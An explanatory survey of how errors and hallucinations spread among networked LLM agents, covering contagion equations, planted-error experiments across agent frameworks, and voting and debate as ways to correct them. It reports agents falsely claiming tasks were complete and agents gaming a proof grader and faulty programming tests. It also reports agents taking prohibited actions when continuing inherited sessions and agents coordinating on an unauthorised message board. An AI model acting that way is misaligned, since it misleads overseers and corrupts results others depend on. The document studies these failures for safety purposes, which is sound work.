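# How hallucinations and errors spread through populations of language-model agents

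## How an error passes from one agent to another

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An agent is such a model run in a loop by a surrounding program, which gives it instructions, lets it use tools such as a web browser or a command line, keeps some form of memory for it, and calls it again after every action. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) divides one turn of the loop into steps in which the model plans an action from its current picture of the task, carries it out, takes in the result, writes to memory and revises the picture. When several agents work together, each also sends messages to the agents connected to it.

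An agent population is a set of agents that can influence one another through messages, memory or a shared environment. Some populations are a handful of copies of one model writing software together. Others may be huge. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, reports that Moltbook, a discussion site that admits only AI agents, had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of opening, though some may not have been active. Many of the experiments on how errors spread used fewer than thirty agents.

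An agent gets its information about a task from the model's training and from its context, which is everything the model reads before producing its next output. The context can include instructions, search results, old notes and other agents' messages, mostly as plain text. If another agent sends a number without explaining how it got it, the receiving agent cannot tell from the message whether the number was measured or guessed.

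### Hallucination and adoption

A hallucination is a claim that a model presents as fact even though it is false or the model's evidence does not support it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two cases. A factuality error contradicts the facts, or whatever the task treats as fact, such as a verified tool output or an answer key. A faithfulness error contradicts the evidence in the agent's context or is not supported by it. An agent that gives a wrong boiling point with no document in its context makes a factuality error. An agent that reports three failures "according to the log" when the log contains none makes a faithfulness error, and probably a factuality error too.

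Xie and colleagues count messages from other agents as part of an agent's evidence. An agent that passes on another agent's false claim is therefore faithful to its evidence but still wrong, and checking its output against its inputs will not reveal the error.

Lin and colleagues use the word more broadly, to cover mistaken actions as well as claims, including an agent's report of a step it never performed. Shapira and colleagues saw this several times with agents running Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus, which reported a task as complete when the state of the computer showed otherwise. A false report of completion also fits the narrower definition, because it is a claim. Such reports are harmful in a group because the next agent has little reason to redo work that another agent has marked as finished.

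Context reuse means placing one agent's output in the text that another agent reads before it acts. Nearly all cooperation between agents works this way. Context reuse exposes the second agent to any error in that output, but the agent may not adopt it. An agent adopts a claim when it asserts the claim or relies on it as a premise, not when it merely repeats the claim or mentions it in order to reject it. Xie and colleagues count a claim as adopted if the agent's output logically implies it, or if the agent's conclusion would fail were the claim removed from its context. The second criterion matters because an agent can rely on an error without stating it.

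Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, use a narrower measure of adoption. They tell a small model (Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with a second run on Mistral-7B-Instruct) how many of its ten peers have accepted a claim, ask for the single word ADOPT or DECLINE, and compute the probability of adoption from the model's internal scores for the two words. This method is simple and takes little compute, but it doesn't show whether the agent would go on to use the claim, so their adoption rates and those of Xie and colleagues measure different things.

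For a whole population, let $X_i(t)$ be 1 if agent $i$ has adopted a given false claim in round $t$, and 0 if it has not. Write $s_i(t)$ for the probability that $X_i(t) = 1$. The average over all $n$ agents,

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(t),$$

is the error's coverage of the population. False consensus is a state in which most of a population holds the same wrong claim and keeps holding it. Xie and colleagues, who go on to put these quantities into equations of contagion, declare false consensus when $S(t)$ passes a threshold fixed in advance and stays above it for a set number of consecutive rounds. The requirement of duration keeps out a rumour that many agents repeat once and then drop.

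### Three channels

An error passes most directly through a message. One agent produces some text, the surrounding program copies it exactly into a second agent's context, and the second agent's model generates its next output from everything in that context. The second agent doesn't receive what the message leaves out, typically the sender's sources and any sign of uncertainty. Lin and colleagues add that agents in different roles see different information, and a receiver without the sender's documents has no easy way to check the sender's claim.

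Memory works over a longer span, because an agent can store an error on one day and act on it on another. The best-known early example comes from Park and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, who put 25 agents running gpt-3.5-turbo into a simulated village for two days of game time. The model could not read an agent's whole history at once. So each agent kept a "memory stream", a dated list of plain-language records of what it had perceived, and a retrieval function chose which records to show the model at each moment. The function gave every record a score,

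$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance},$$

with each term scaled to run from 0 to 1. Recency shrank by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the agent had last retrieved the record. Importance was a rating from 1 to 10 that the model itself gave when it created the record. Relevance was the similarity in meaning between the record and the situation at hand. The highest-scoring records that fitted went into the prompt.

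No term in this sum measures whether a record is true. Recency is measured from the last retrieval, so a false record that an agent uses often will keep scoring well.

The agents also reflected whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a game day. The model generated three questions about the agent's 100 latest records, retrieved records relevant to each question, and wrote general conclusions with pointers to the records behind them. Those conclusions went back into the memory stream, where later reflections could build on them. Several layers of inference could therefore rest on one false observation, and the retrieval function could return a conclusion without that observation.

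Most of the news the agents passed on was true. By the end of the two days, the number of agents who knew that one villager was running for mayor had risen from one to eight, and the number who knew about a planned party from one to thirteen. Park and colleagues traced each agent's knowledge to an actual conversation. But when they interviewed the agents, they also found embellishment. Isabella correctly confirmed that the candidate was running but added that he would make an announcement the next day, though the two of them had never discussed one. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, apparently confusing him with the eighteenth-century economist in the model's training data. Another agent, Tom, was certain that he would discuss the election at the party but unsure whether there was a party, because he had retrieved his plan for it but not the memory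 of hearing about it.

Agents rarely invented things outright. Of 453 answers about which other villagers an agent knew, six (1.3%) were hallucinated. The model tested is now long out of date, so this rate should not be applied to current models. The findings also come from interviews, so they show that agents embellish, but not whether the embellishments spread to other agents.

OpenClaw, the open-source agent framework that Shapira and colleagues studied in February 2026, keeps an agent's long-term memory and daily logs in ordinary text files. It prompts the agent to save important information before the framework compresses its context. The agent can edit all of these files, including its own operating instructions. Lin and colleagues list common problems when agents condense their history like this: the summary becomes too general, omits a crucial detail, or distorts what it keeps.

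Finally, agents can leave text in a shared environment such as a file, a code library or a message board. The writer may not know who will read it, and the reader may find it long after the writer has stopped running. Clark recounts in *Import AI 472* (2026) that researchers at Google DeepMind gave 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro a shared library, a public board and direct messages, and set them 71 mathematical problems. Whenever the automatic grader accepted a proof, the system added it to the library. After the agents had genuinely solved 37 problems, one found a trick that made the grader accept worthless proofs, and the trick spread through the library just as the genuine proofs had. Within 27 minutes, the grader had accepted worthless proofs for the other 34 problems.

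Corrections pass between agents the same way errors do. *Prove2Me* (2026), a paper on a shared platform where agents formalise mathematics, describes a case where one agent built a proof sketch on a faulty theorem. A second agent disproved the theorem. The first then posted a version with the missing boundary condition, and this version completed that branch of the proof.

### One misread figure

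An invented example shows how the channels can combine. Several agents are helping a town choose a water filter. The first agent reads a trial report in which filter B removed 8.1% of a pollutant, misreads this as 81%, and writes "filter B: 81%" in its log next to correct figures of around 40% for the other filters. The next day, a second agent asks for the results. The first agent no longer has the report in its context, so it retrieves its log and sends that as a message. The second agent summarizes the log in one line in the team's shared folder, writing that filter B clearly outperforms the alternatives. A third agent opens the folder and writes a plan to buy filter B and cancel the remaining trials.

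Only the first agent misread its evidence, and the other two adopted the error by relying faithfully on what they read. The third agent's plan depends entirely on the 81% figure but doesn't state it, so a search for "81%" would miss the plan. The plan also cancels the trials that would have exposed the mistake. If the first agent later reads the summary and the plan, they will appear to be independent support for its own misreading. In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn of this pattern, in which early errors enter memory as assumptions and later reappear as apparent corroboration.

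Suppose a fourth agent, which has seen none of the other agents' output, opens the original report and also reads 81%, because the decimal point is faint in the scan. Four agents now hold the same wrong claim, but only two of them got it from another agent.

### What spreads, and what only seems to

Agents pass on purported facts, such as the filter's score, but they also pass on behaviours and beliefs about their situation, such as whether anyone enforces a rule. "Belief" is used here as Li and colleagues use it, to mean a commitment that an agent system stores, updates and lets guide its actions. It does not imply that a model believes things as a person does. In the DeepMind experiment, a belief led to a behaviour. In *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, the forum user skybrian reproduces the written reasoning of one agent that saw the bogus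 proofs succeed, concluded that the prompt's threat of zero credit was a bluff, and joined in.

The distinction matters for stopping the spread. Checking the source refutes a false fact, but not the observation that the grader accepts bogus proofs, because that observation is true. A behaviour can pass between agents without one copying the other's text. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that cheated on programming tests after seeing a teammate's cheat. In the experiment where he checked for copying, all of them had written original code.

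Vaid's experiments also help distinguish transmitted errors from errors that agents make independently. He gave agents problems with one faulty test, which only code written to exploit it could pass, and forbade them to write such code. Agents that did so anyway were reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the grading to earn a passing score. When agents running gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16 that shared a record of past submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a cheat marked "accepted" went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

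Contagion does not explain all the cheating in those teams, because 33% of the team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Lone agents that received the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases. The first-round errors were correlated, meaning that several agents made the same mistake because they shared a cause, here a model and a prompt. Isolating transmission requires holding the shared cause fixed and varying only the exposure. When Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, this model's cheating rate rose from 44% with none to 96% with one. That effect is large, but considerably smaller than the jump from 7% to 94% suggests. It also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it was shown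 an accepted cheat.

Agents can start looping without any false claim. Two agents loop when each one's output prompts the other to do the same thing again and neither has a rule for stopping. In the simulated village, a conversation continued until one of the two agents chose to end it. Shapira and colleagues observed a loop in a single agent, which kept answering emails it had already answered because its instructions contained no stopping condition. They fixed this by restricting the agent to unread emails. The fix would fail if the correspondent were an agent with the same instructions, since every reply would arrive as a new unread email. According to the passages posted by skybrian, some agents in the DeepMind experiment looped on their own and kept asking for new problems after none remained. Loops between agents waste computing time, and each pass gives the agents another chance to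 adopt any false claim in the exchange.

Researchers disagree about whether connected agents amplify or correct errors on balance. One view is that they amplify errors, because every reuse of a claim gives it another chance of being adopted and tends to remove the record of where it came from. The opposing view is that groups correct errors, because more readers means more chances that one of them objects, as happened on Prove2Me. A third view is that neither is true in general, and that the outcome depends on who reads whom, who checks, and what the group keeps. These views partly overlap. Xie and colleagues, who stress amplification, grant that groups filter out independent slips well and attribute the problem to repeated context reuse. The disagreement is largely about questions that experiments can address, such as how readily agents adopt what their peers tell them, whether errors average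 out in larger populations, whether they fade over long runs, and whether checking claims and cleaning memory work. The answers would also help show how much anyone gains by running many AI researchers in parallel.

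## The view that connected agents amplify errors

A mistake made by an agent working alone affects only that agent's later work, but in a connected group, every agent that adopts the mistake can pass it on. If agents pick up errors faster than they drop them, a single error can mislead the whole group. Xie and colleagues make the fullest case for this view, using a model borrowed from epidemiology as well as experiments on six popular frameworks for building groups of agents.

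### The contagion model

The model follows a single false claim. As before, $s_i(t)$ is the probability that agent $i$ has adopted the claim in round $t$. An agent that holds the claim may drop it, by forgetting it, correcting itself or checking a source. The recovery rate δ is the chance of this per round. An agent that does not hold the claim may adopt it from the agents whose output it reads. Writing $f_i(t)$ for the chance of that gives

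$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\,f_i(t).$$

The first term covers an agent that already held the claim and kept it, and the second covers an agent that newly adopts it.

To find $f_i(t)$, Xie and colleagues assume that every agent holding the claim gets one chance per round to pass it to each of its readers, and that these chances are independent. The transmission probability β is the chance that one such exposure makes the reader adopt the claim. Agent $j$ holds the claim with probability $s_j(t)$, so it converts agent $i$ with probability $\beta s_j(t)$ and fails with probability $1-\beta s_j(t)$. Agent $i$ escapes only if every agent it reads fails. Multiplying the failures together gives the chance of escape, and therefore

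$$f_i(t) = 1 - \prod_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} \bigl(1-\beta s_j(t)\bigr),$$

where $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of agents that $i$ reads. Suppose β is 0.37. A reader with one peer that certainly holds the claim adopts it 37% of the time. Two such peers raise the figure to 60%, and three to 75%. The formula ignores where the peers got the claim, so three agents repeating one misread number count for as much as three separate readings. It also treats the spread as simple contagion, in which a single endorsing peer can be enough, and that is an assumption for experiments on adoption thresholds to check.

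Early on, hardly any agent holds the claim, so every $s_i(t)$ is small. Then $1-s_i(t)$ is close to 1, products of two small probabilities are negligible, and $f_i(t)$ is roughly β times the sum of the $s_j(t)$. Let $A$ be a table with a 1 in row $i$, column $j$ if agent $i$ reads agent $j$, and a 0 otherwise. The update for the whole group becomes

$$\mathbf{s}(t+1) \approx \bigl[(1-\delta)I + \beta A\bigr]\,\mathbf{s}(t),$$

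where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged. Each round multiplies the list of probabilities by the same matrix. Over many rounds such a process grows or shrinks by a constant factor, here $(1-\delta)+\beta\rho(A)$. The error grows if this factor is above 1, which means

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta.$$

The spectral radius of the network, $\rho(A)$, is roughly the number of agents that read each copy of a claim per round as the claim circulates. In a mesh of $n$ agents, where every agent reads every other, each copy has $n-1$ readers, so $\rho(A) = n-1$. In a star with a hub and four workers, a claim goes from the hub to four workers in one round, and from each worker back to the hub in the next. The number of copies quadruples every two rounds, which averages to doubling each round, so $\rho(A) = 2$.

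### A mesh of four agents

Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ from groups of five agents over five rounds, with 20 trials for each topology. For the mesh they got β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. Take a smaller mesh of four agents as an illustration, so that $\rho(A) = 3$. The growth factor is

$$(1-0.025) + 0.37 \times 3 = 2.085,$$

and an error that few agents hold roughly doubles each round.

Doubling can't last long in a group of four agents. If one agent is certain to hold the claim at the start, the full equation predicts that average coverage rises from 25% to 52% after one round, then to 76%, 89% and 95%. Coverage settles near 97%, because agents that drop the claim soon adopt it again.

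To stop the early growth, β would have to fall below 0.025/3, or about 0.008, which is less than one adoption in 120 exposures and about a forty-fourth of the fitted value. Faster recovery alone could not stop the growth, because with β at 0.37, δ would have to exceed 1.11, and a probability cannot exceed 1. Even if every agent dropped the error one round after adopting it, each would have passed it to 1.11 others on average. For a densely connected group, the model implies that keeping agents from adopting errors matters more than getting them to recover. The defence that Xie and colleagues propose, which screens claims before other agents read them, works mainly by lowering β.

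The fitted values are less reliable than the algebra. The error in these trials was a meaningless random codeword, and an agent counted as infected once its output contained the exact string. A codeword is easy to track, but an agent has no reason to doubt or drop it, and repeating a string does not meet the paper's own definition of adoption. The fit also adjusts two parameters to match only four points on each curve. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to logs of runs with meaningful false claims, the curves missed the data by a root mean square of about 17 percentage points. The example shows how fast an error can spread under these assumptions, but it doesn't estimate how fast ordinary hallucinations spread.

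### One-way chains

In a strictly one-way chain, each agent reads only the output of the agent before it, so $\rho(A) = 0$. The growth condition becomes $0 > \delta$, which is never true. Yet in the five-agent chain that Xie and colleagues tested, coverage reached 92%, with a fitted $\beta$ of 0.92.

The algebra is correct, but it describes only the long run. In a chain, claims pass in one direction and the last agent has no readers. After four steps the claim has no new agents to reach and agents can only drop it, so the error eventually dies out, as the condition implies. But the fitted δ for the chain was 0.005, at which rate an agent takes about 138 rounds to have an even chance of dropping the claim, and the run lasted only five rounds.

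Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, derive a similar threshold under the usual assumption that every agent can influence every other through some path. One-way chains and other workflows that only move forward don't meet this assumption. *Contagion Networks* (2026) gives another reason not to read too much into the spectral radius. It reports a value of 1.402 for a fully connected group and 1.002 for a chain, where 1 means that the network adds nothing. But these values are for the spread of a preference in how agents graded work, and in practice that preference weakened in the chain.

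For a chain it makes more sense to ask how likely the error is to reach the end. If each agent gets one chance to pass it on and β is 0.92, it reaches the fifth agent with probability $0.92^4$, or about 72%. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, extend this idea to any workflow that finishes. They treat each call to an agent as a separate step, so that even a feedback loop unrolls into a one-way graph. They run the same task with and without a planted error, measure how much the error changes each agent's input and output, and fit each agent's response. Adding up the effects along every path then takes a finite sum,

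$$I + W + W^2 + \dots + W^L,$$

where $W$ records how strongly each step passes a disturbance to the next and $L$ is the length of the longest path. No long-run condition enters. Across six workflows and three Qwen models, the predicted ranking of conditions by susceptibility had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured one, against 0.47 for a regression that skipped the individual agents.

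### Planted errors in working frameworks

Xie and colleagues also tested whether a meaningful falsehood spreads through agents working on a task. They ran LangChain and MetaGPT as chains, LangGraph and CrewAI as stars, and AutoGen and CAMEL as meshes, with three or four agents in each. They don't name the model the agents ran on. The first agent's standing instructions contained the falsehood, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted it by the end of every run. In LangChain, an average of 89.2% of agents adopted it, with wide variation between runs.

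Some of these groups included a reviewer or a quality-assurance agent, but it made little difference. In the LangChain pipeline, for instance, the reviewer saw only the documents earlier agents had produced. If those documents all assume the data source has moved, a reviewer can find them consistent and approve them.

In the two star frameworks, an error planted with the hub reached 100% adoption, while one planted with a worker reached only 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. This supports the prediction that a hub is the most dangerous place for an error, but the low figures for workers count against the model's use of one β for every link. With the value fitted for the star, 0.67, a worker's error would soon reach the hub and then everyone else. The workers probably followed the hub's instructions far more readily than the hub adopted what a worker said.

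The evidence that errors become harder to correct over time is weaker than it looks. Xie and colleagues intervened in a workflow at its second, fourth or sixth step and found that the error had already contaminated an average of 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds, respectively. They take this as a sign that groups become harder to correct as later work builds on an error. That is plausible, since someone has to find and redo all the dependent work. But they measured contamination before the intervention, which can only accumulate over time, and not whether the correction then succeeded.

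Another result in the same paper is evidence against the amplification view. When the error arrived as an ordinary message stating a false claim, rather than in an agent's instructions, it rarely reached the final product. In most combinations of framework and task, it got through in few or none of 60 runs. The highest rate was 46.7%, for MetaGPT on mathematical problems. Claims that a simulated attacker had worded to seem legitimate got through in 85% to 100% of runs in most frameworks. So β varies with the kind of claim and the setting, even within one group of agents. Accidental hallucinations probably get through at rates between these extremes. They are seldom presented as authoritative, but they often appear in another agent's finished work, as the 81% figure for the water filter did, with nothing nearby to contradict them.

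Niu and colleagues tested the model more directly, with six agents running grok-4.3 on 36 invented two-choice tasks. They planted an error in one agent and varied how many others it was linked to. With two, four and five links, the error spread to an average of 0.667, 1.333 and 1.667 neighbours. That is a third of the exposed neighbours each time, so adoptions grew in proportion to links, as the linear approximation predicts.

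They then let the spread run its course on 12 of the tasks. It ended with 20%, 33% and 33% of the other agents holding the error. The product formula predicts a wider spread, because it gives each agent that hasn't adopted the error a new chance of doing so every round. With β at a third, almost everyone in a full mesh would soon adopt it. In the experiment, most agents that resisted at first kept resisting, even after some of their peers had accepted the error. The set-up was small and its messages may have been unusually easy to resist, but the result suggests that repeating a claim is less persuasive than the formula assumes. Niu and colleagues also prove that density stops mattering for early growth if each sender divides a fixed amount of influence among its readers. Extra links therefore speed up early growth only if the sender influences each new reader about as much as it already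 influences the others.

Ju, Wang and colleagues gave an earlier demonstration in *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (2024). They put five agents in a group chat for three rounds, after altering the model behind one of them to give a wrong answer to a factual question, for example that the baseball player Kenny Lofton plays football. The agents ran Vicuna 7B, LLaMA 3 8B or Gemma 7B, all small models that newer ones have long replaced. After the chat, the unaltered agents gave the planted answer in 38% to 51% of cases on one set of questions and 22% to 43% on another. The share rose with each round. When agents stored the chat and later retrieved parts of it, it could still influence their answers after the altered agent had gone.

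Part of this spread came from persuasion. Ju and colleagues had also trained the altered agent to back its claims with invented evidence. This raised the share of Vicuna agents giving the planted answer on the first set of questions from 23% to 42%. For the other two models, it added only two to four points. The other agents also influenced the altered one. The altered Vicuna agent gave its planted answer 98.6% of the time when alone, but only 62.7% of the time after talking to the others. The altered Gemma agent shifted about as much, and the altered LLaMA agent hardly at all.

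### When facts become prose

In practice, each agent processes the claims it receives, which may make an error harder to recognise. The contagion model leaves this out because it follows a claim that stays the same as it spreads. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, studied this processing in a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. A researcher extracted figures from company filings, an analyst computed changes and ratios, a writer turned them into prose, and a reviewer checked the report for consistency without seeing the filings. The paper gives the example of a wrong figure for Boeing's cost of goods sold, $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst derives an 8.3% rise from it, the writer attributes the rise to supply-chain trouble, and the reviewer approves the analysis. To check the explanation, a reader must first work out which number it is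 based on.

Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong numbers in the researcher agent's output across 140 questions. The agents ran gpt-4o-mini, and a separate model, gpt-4o, checked each agent's output for suspicious claims without access to the filings. It flagged 72.0% of the planted errors in the researcher's output, 60.4% in the analyst's, 53.2% in the writer's and 50.9% in the reviewer's.

Some of that decline may reflect errors that had already disappeared. When a writer leaves out a wrong figure, it removes the error without noticing, and a checker can no longer flag it. In a second version of the chain, which ran gemini-2.5-flash with no checks, only 60.7% of the planted errors were still in the final report.

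In the second version, Singh and Pawar placed an automatic check at each handoff, which compared the numbers in the text with reference values and flagged any mismatch to the next agent. The share of errors that escaped was 24.6% at the first handoff, 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the third. They conclude that an error buried in prose is nearly impossible to recover.

These escape probabilities overstate the change. The margins of error show that each is a share of all 346 planted errors, including those that earlier checks had removed. Only about a quarter of the errors remained in the text at the third handoff. Dividing the errors caught by the errors still present gives a rough correction.

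| Handoff | Reported escape probability | Errors still in the text | Approximate share of those caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher to analyst | 24.6% | 96.8% | 78% |
| Analyst to writer | 48.3% | 70.2% | 74% |
| Writer to reviewer | 89.3% | 24.6% | 43% |

By this calculation, turning raw figures into derived ones had little effect on the check, but turning them into prose had a large effect. The errors that reached the third handoff had already passed two checks, so they may have been harder to catch from the start. Singh and Pawar multiply the three reported probabilities to predict how many errors survive, which is unsound for the same reason. This predicts a survival rate of 10.6%, but the measured rate was 16.2%. They attribute the gap to reformatted and rounded numbers that the checks missed.

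They also compare early checking with late checking. With a check at every handoff, 16.2% of the errors survived, compared with 58.4% with a single check after the last agent. But the final check could only flag errors, because no agent came after it to correct them. The difference therefore reflects the benefit of acting on a check as much as the benefit of checking early.

The errors discussed so far were planted, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes a small experiment in which they arose on their own. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles. GPT-3.5 then repeatedly rewrote each article in different styles, such as a humorous version or one for teenagers, and answered the questions from each new version. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, an average loss of about 6% of the remaining correct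 answers per rewrite. However, the score doesn't distinguish false statements from missing information, and a humorous rewrite will naturally leave things out. Both models have also long been superseded, but small losses still compound in newer models when each rewrite is based on the previous one.

### Where the first error comes from

Xie's model begins with an error already in place. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) also covers how a deviation starts, though it deals with prohibited behaviour rather than false facts. Wu, Ying and colleagues, who work at Tencent's Zhuque Lab, wrote it after reports that OpenAI agents on separate tasks had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. They divide the course of such behaviour into mutation, contagion and recovery. A mutation is a deviation that an agent begins without having seen another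 agent do it. It changes only the content of that agent's session, not the underlying model.

Mutations can be rare and still be almost certain to happen somewhere. If each decision has a probability $p$ of producing one, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one among $M$ decisions is

$$1-(1-p)^M.$$

If each decision has an independent one in 10,000 chance of a mutation, a population that makes 10,000 decisions has a 63% chance of at least one mutation. Agents that share a model and a prompt may well deviate together, which would make this calculation less reliable.

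What happens next depends on a reproduction number, the average number of sessions that one affected session goes on to affect. If all sessions are alike, it is

$$R_0 = d\,q,$$

where $d$ is the number of sessions that receive material from an affected one before it recovers or someone isolates it, and $q$ is the chance that a recipient adopts the behaviour. This is essentially Xie's condition in another form. In the mesh of four, an affected agent has three readers per round and recovers after 40 rounds on average, so $d$ is 120. With $q$ at 0.37, $R_0$ is about 44, the same factor by which β had to fall. Nobody can affect 44 others in a group of four, so the number measures the distance from the threshold rather than the size of an outbreak. Below the threshold, one mutation leads to $1/(1-R_0)$ affected sessions on average, counting the first. That is two when $R_0$ is 0.5 and ten when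 it is 0.9, so even a group that is safe by this test can see sizeable outbreaks.

A low failure rate in tests of single agents offers limited reassurance, because such tests mostly measure $p$, while the size of an outbreak depends on $q$ and $d$. Wu and colleagues looked for a gap between $p$ and $q$ in 20 scenarios with Qwen3.8-27B, deepseek-v4-flash and two versions of GLM-5.3. On normal tasks, the agents took a prohibited action in 0% to 5% of cases. When they took over a session in which a predecessor was about to take such an action, and were told only to continue, they took it in 40% to 95% of cases. Every model took the action more often in this condition than when it received the same harmful request directly. For deepseek-v4-flash, the rate was 85%, compared with 40% for the direct request.

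They also found that $d$ may be larger than designers intend. In the default set-up of one widely used coding agent, two supposedly separate software containers joined the same network, and a test message passed from one to the other. A table $A$ based on the design documents would have omitted that link.

The two experiments do not show an epidemic. The inherited sessions were artificial, written by another model with weakened safeguards. Each scenario ran once per condition, and even zero failures in 20 cases is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 14%. Most importantly, Wu and colleagues followed the behaviour across only one handoff. They did not test whether the affected agents would pass it on, so they could not estimate $R_0$, and they report no cascade.

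## The view that groups of agents correct errors

An agent that reads a false claim may recognize that it is false, whereas in the contagion model every extra reader is another chance for the claim to spread. When several agents answer the same question separately, those that get it right can also outvote those that get it wrong. The case for group correction starts from the mathematics of voting, which is much older than language models.

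### Independent votes

The French mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a group that votes on a question with one right and one wrong answer. If the group has an odd number of members $n$, and each is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{j=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{n-j}.$$

The sum covers every outcome in which more than half the members are right. When $p$ is above one half, $P_n$ rises towards 1 as the group grows. Eleven agents that are each right 70% of the time give a majority that is right about 92% of the time. When $p$ is below one half, the majority is right less often than a single member. Eleven agents that are each right 40% of the time give a majority that is right about 25% of the time.

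The theorem assumes that errors are independent, so that one agent's mistake doesn't make another agent more likely to make the same mistake. Copies of one model often violate this assumption. If eleven agents always made the same mistakes, voting wouldn't help, and they would still be right 70% of the time. Communication between agents can also make their errors dependent. If several agents read the water-filter report separately, those that read 8.1% can outvote the one that read 81%, but if they all rely on the first agent's log, they will vote unanimously for 81%.

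Voting can work even when most agents are wrong, provided the wrong votes are split. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that the right answer only has to be more likely than any other single answer. Suppose a question has four options, and each agent picks the right one 40% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time. Let $\Delta$ be the right answer's lead over its nearest rival, here 0.2, and $K$ the number of options. A group of $N > K/\Delta^2$ agents then chooses correctly with a probability of at least

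$$1-e^{-\left(\Delta\sqrt{N/K}\,-\,1\right)^{2}}.$$

In the example, this guarantee starts above 100 agents and reaches 63% at 400. The true figure at 400 agents is well above 99%, so the bound is very conservative.

Groups of agents may be able to correct hallucinations because invented details often vary from one attempt to the next. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* that copies of gpt-3.5-turbo tended to give different answers when the model was unsure of a fact. When the copies all gave the same answer, it was very difficult to persuade any of them to change it. If some copies each invent a different date, none of those dates is likely to win a vote against the correct date given by most copies.

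### What discussion adds

Agents in a simple vote learn nothing from each other. Du and colleagues tested multi-agent debate, in which agents exchange reasons. Each agent first answers the question alone. The surrounding program then adds the other agents' answers and reasoning to each agent's context and prompts it for an updated answer, repeating this for a set number of rounds. Most of the tests used three agents running gpt-3.5-turbo and two rounds of debate.

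Debate improved accuracy on every task tested. Accuracy rose from 66% with one agent to 74% with debate on short biographies of computer scientists, and from 64% to 71% on a broad set of exam questions. Asking one agent to criticise and revise its own answer was less useful than debate, and it lowered accuracy on the exam questions to 58%.

Sometimes a debate produced a right answer that no agent had started with. In one problem, someone downloads a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute. When the download is 40% complete, the computer takes 20 minutes to restart, and the download has to begin again. Google's Bard answered 100 minutes and ChatGPT answered 120. After reading Bard's wrong answer, ChatGPT worked out the correct total of 160, which a vote between the original answers could not have produced. On 20 such problems, Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved 14, and the two together solved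 17.

However, Du and colleagues saw some debates settle on wrong answers, which the agents then confidently affirmed. They describe the agents as rather agreeable, and found that encouraging them in the prompt to stick to their own solutions led to longer debates and better final answers.

Debate among several agents may help by providing more answers to choose from and by letting the agents discuss them. To separate these effects, Choi and colleagues compared a vote by five agents before any discussion with a vote after it. The table shows some of their results alongside those of Du and colleagues. "Debate" here means two rounds in which every agent reads all the others' answers.

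| Agents | Test | One agent | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × gpt-3.5-turbo | Arithmetic | 67% | 69% | 82% |
| 3 × gpt-3.5-turbo | School mathematics | 77% | 81% | 85% |
| 5 × Qwen2.5-7B | Arithmetic | 81% | 99% | 76% |
| 5 × Qwen2.5-7B | School mathematics | 87% | 94% | 89% |
| 5 × Qwen2.5-7B | Average of seven tests | 72% | 77% | 74% |
| 5 × Llama 3.1 8B | Average of seven tests | 62% | 72% | 69% |

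For both newer models, most of the gain came from voting, and discussion reduced it on average. Longer debates lowered accuracy more, and after five rounds the Qwen agents averaged 70.5%, slightly below a single agent. Debate beat voting by a point or two on some questions, such as those on professional medicine. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored about 94% on school mathematics with either method.

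The opposite result for gpt-3.5-turbo on arithmetic is based on three voters and 100 questions. If three agents are each right 67% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority should be right about 75% of the time, but it was right only 69% of the time. Either chance or correlated errors could explain the difference. The comparison by Choi and colleagues is better evidence because it covers more tests and more voters, although all of these models are now far behind the best available.

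To explain why discussion adds so little, Choi and colleagues model it as a process like drawing balls from an urn. Picture an agent's opinion as an urn holding seven balls marked with the right answer and three marked with a wrong one. To answer, the agent draws a ball at random and puts it back. After reading the group's answers, it adds one ball for each. Suppose it reads five answers, each with a 70% chance of being right. On average, 3.5 of the new balls carry the right answer, and the expected share of right balls becomes

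$$\frac{7+3.5}{10+5} = 0.7,$$

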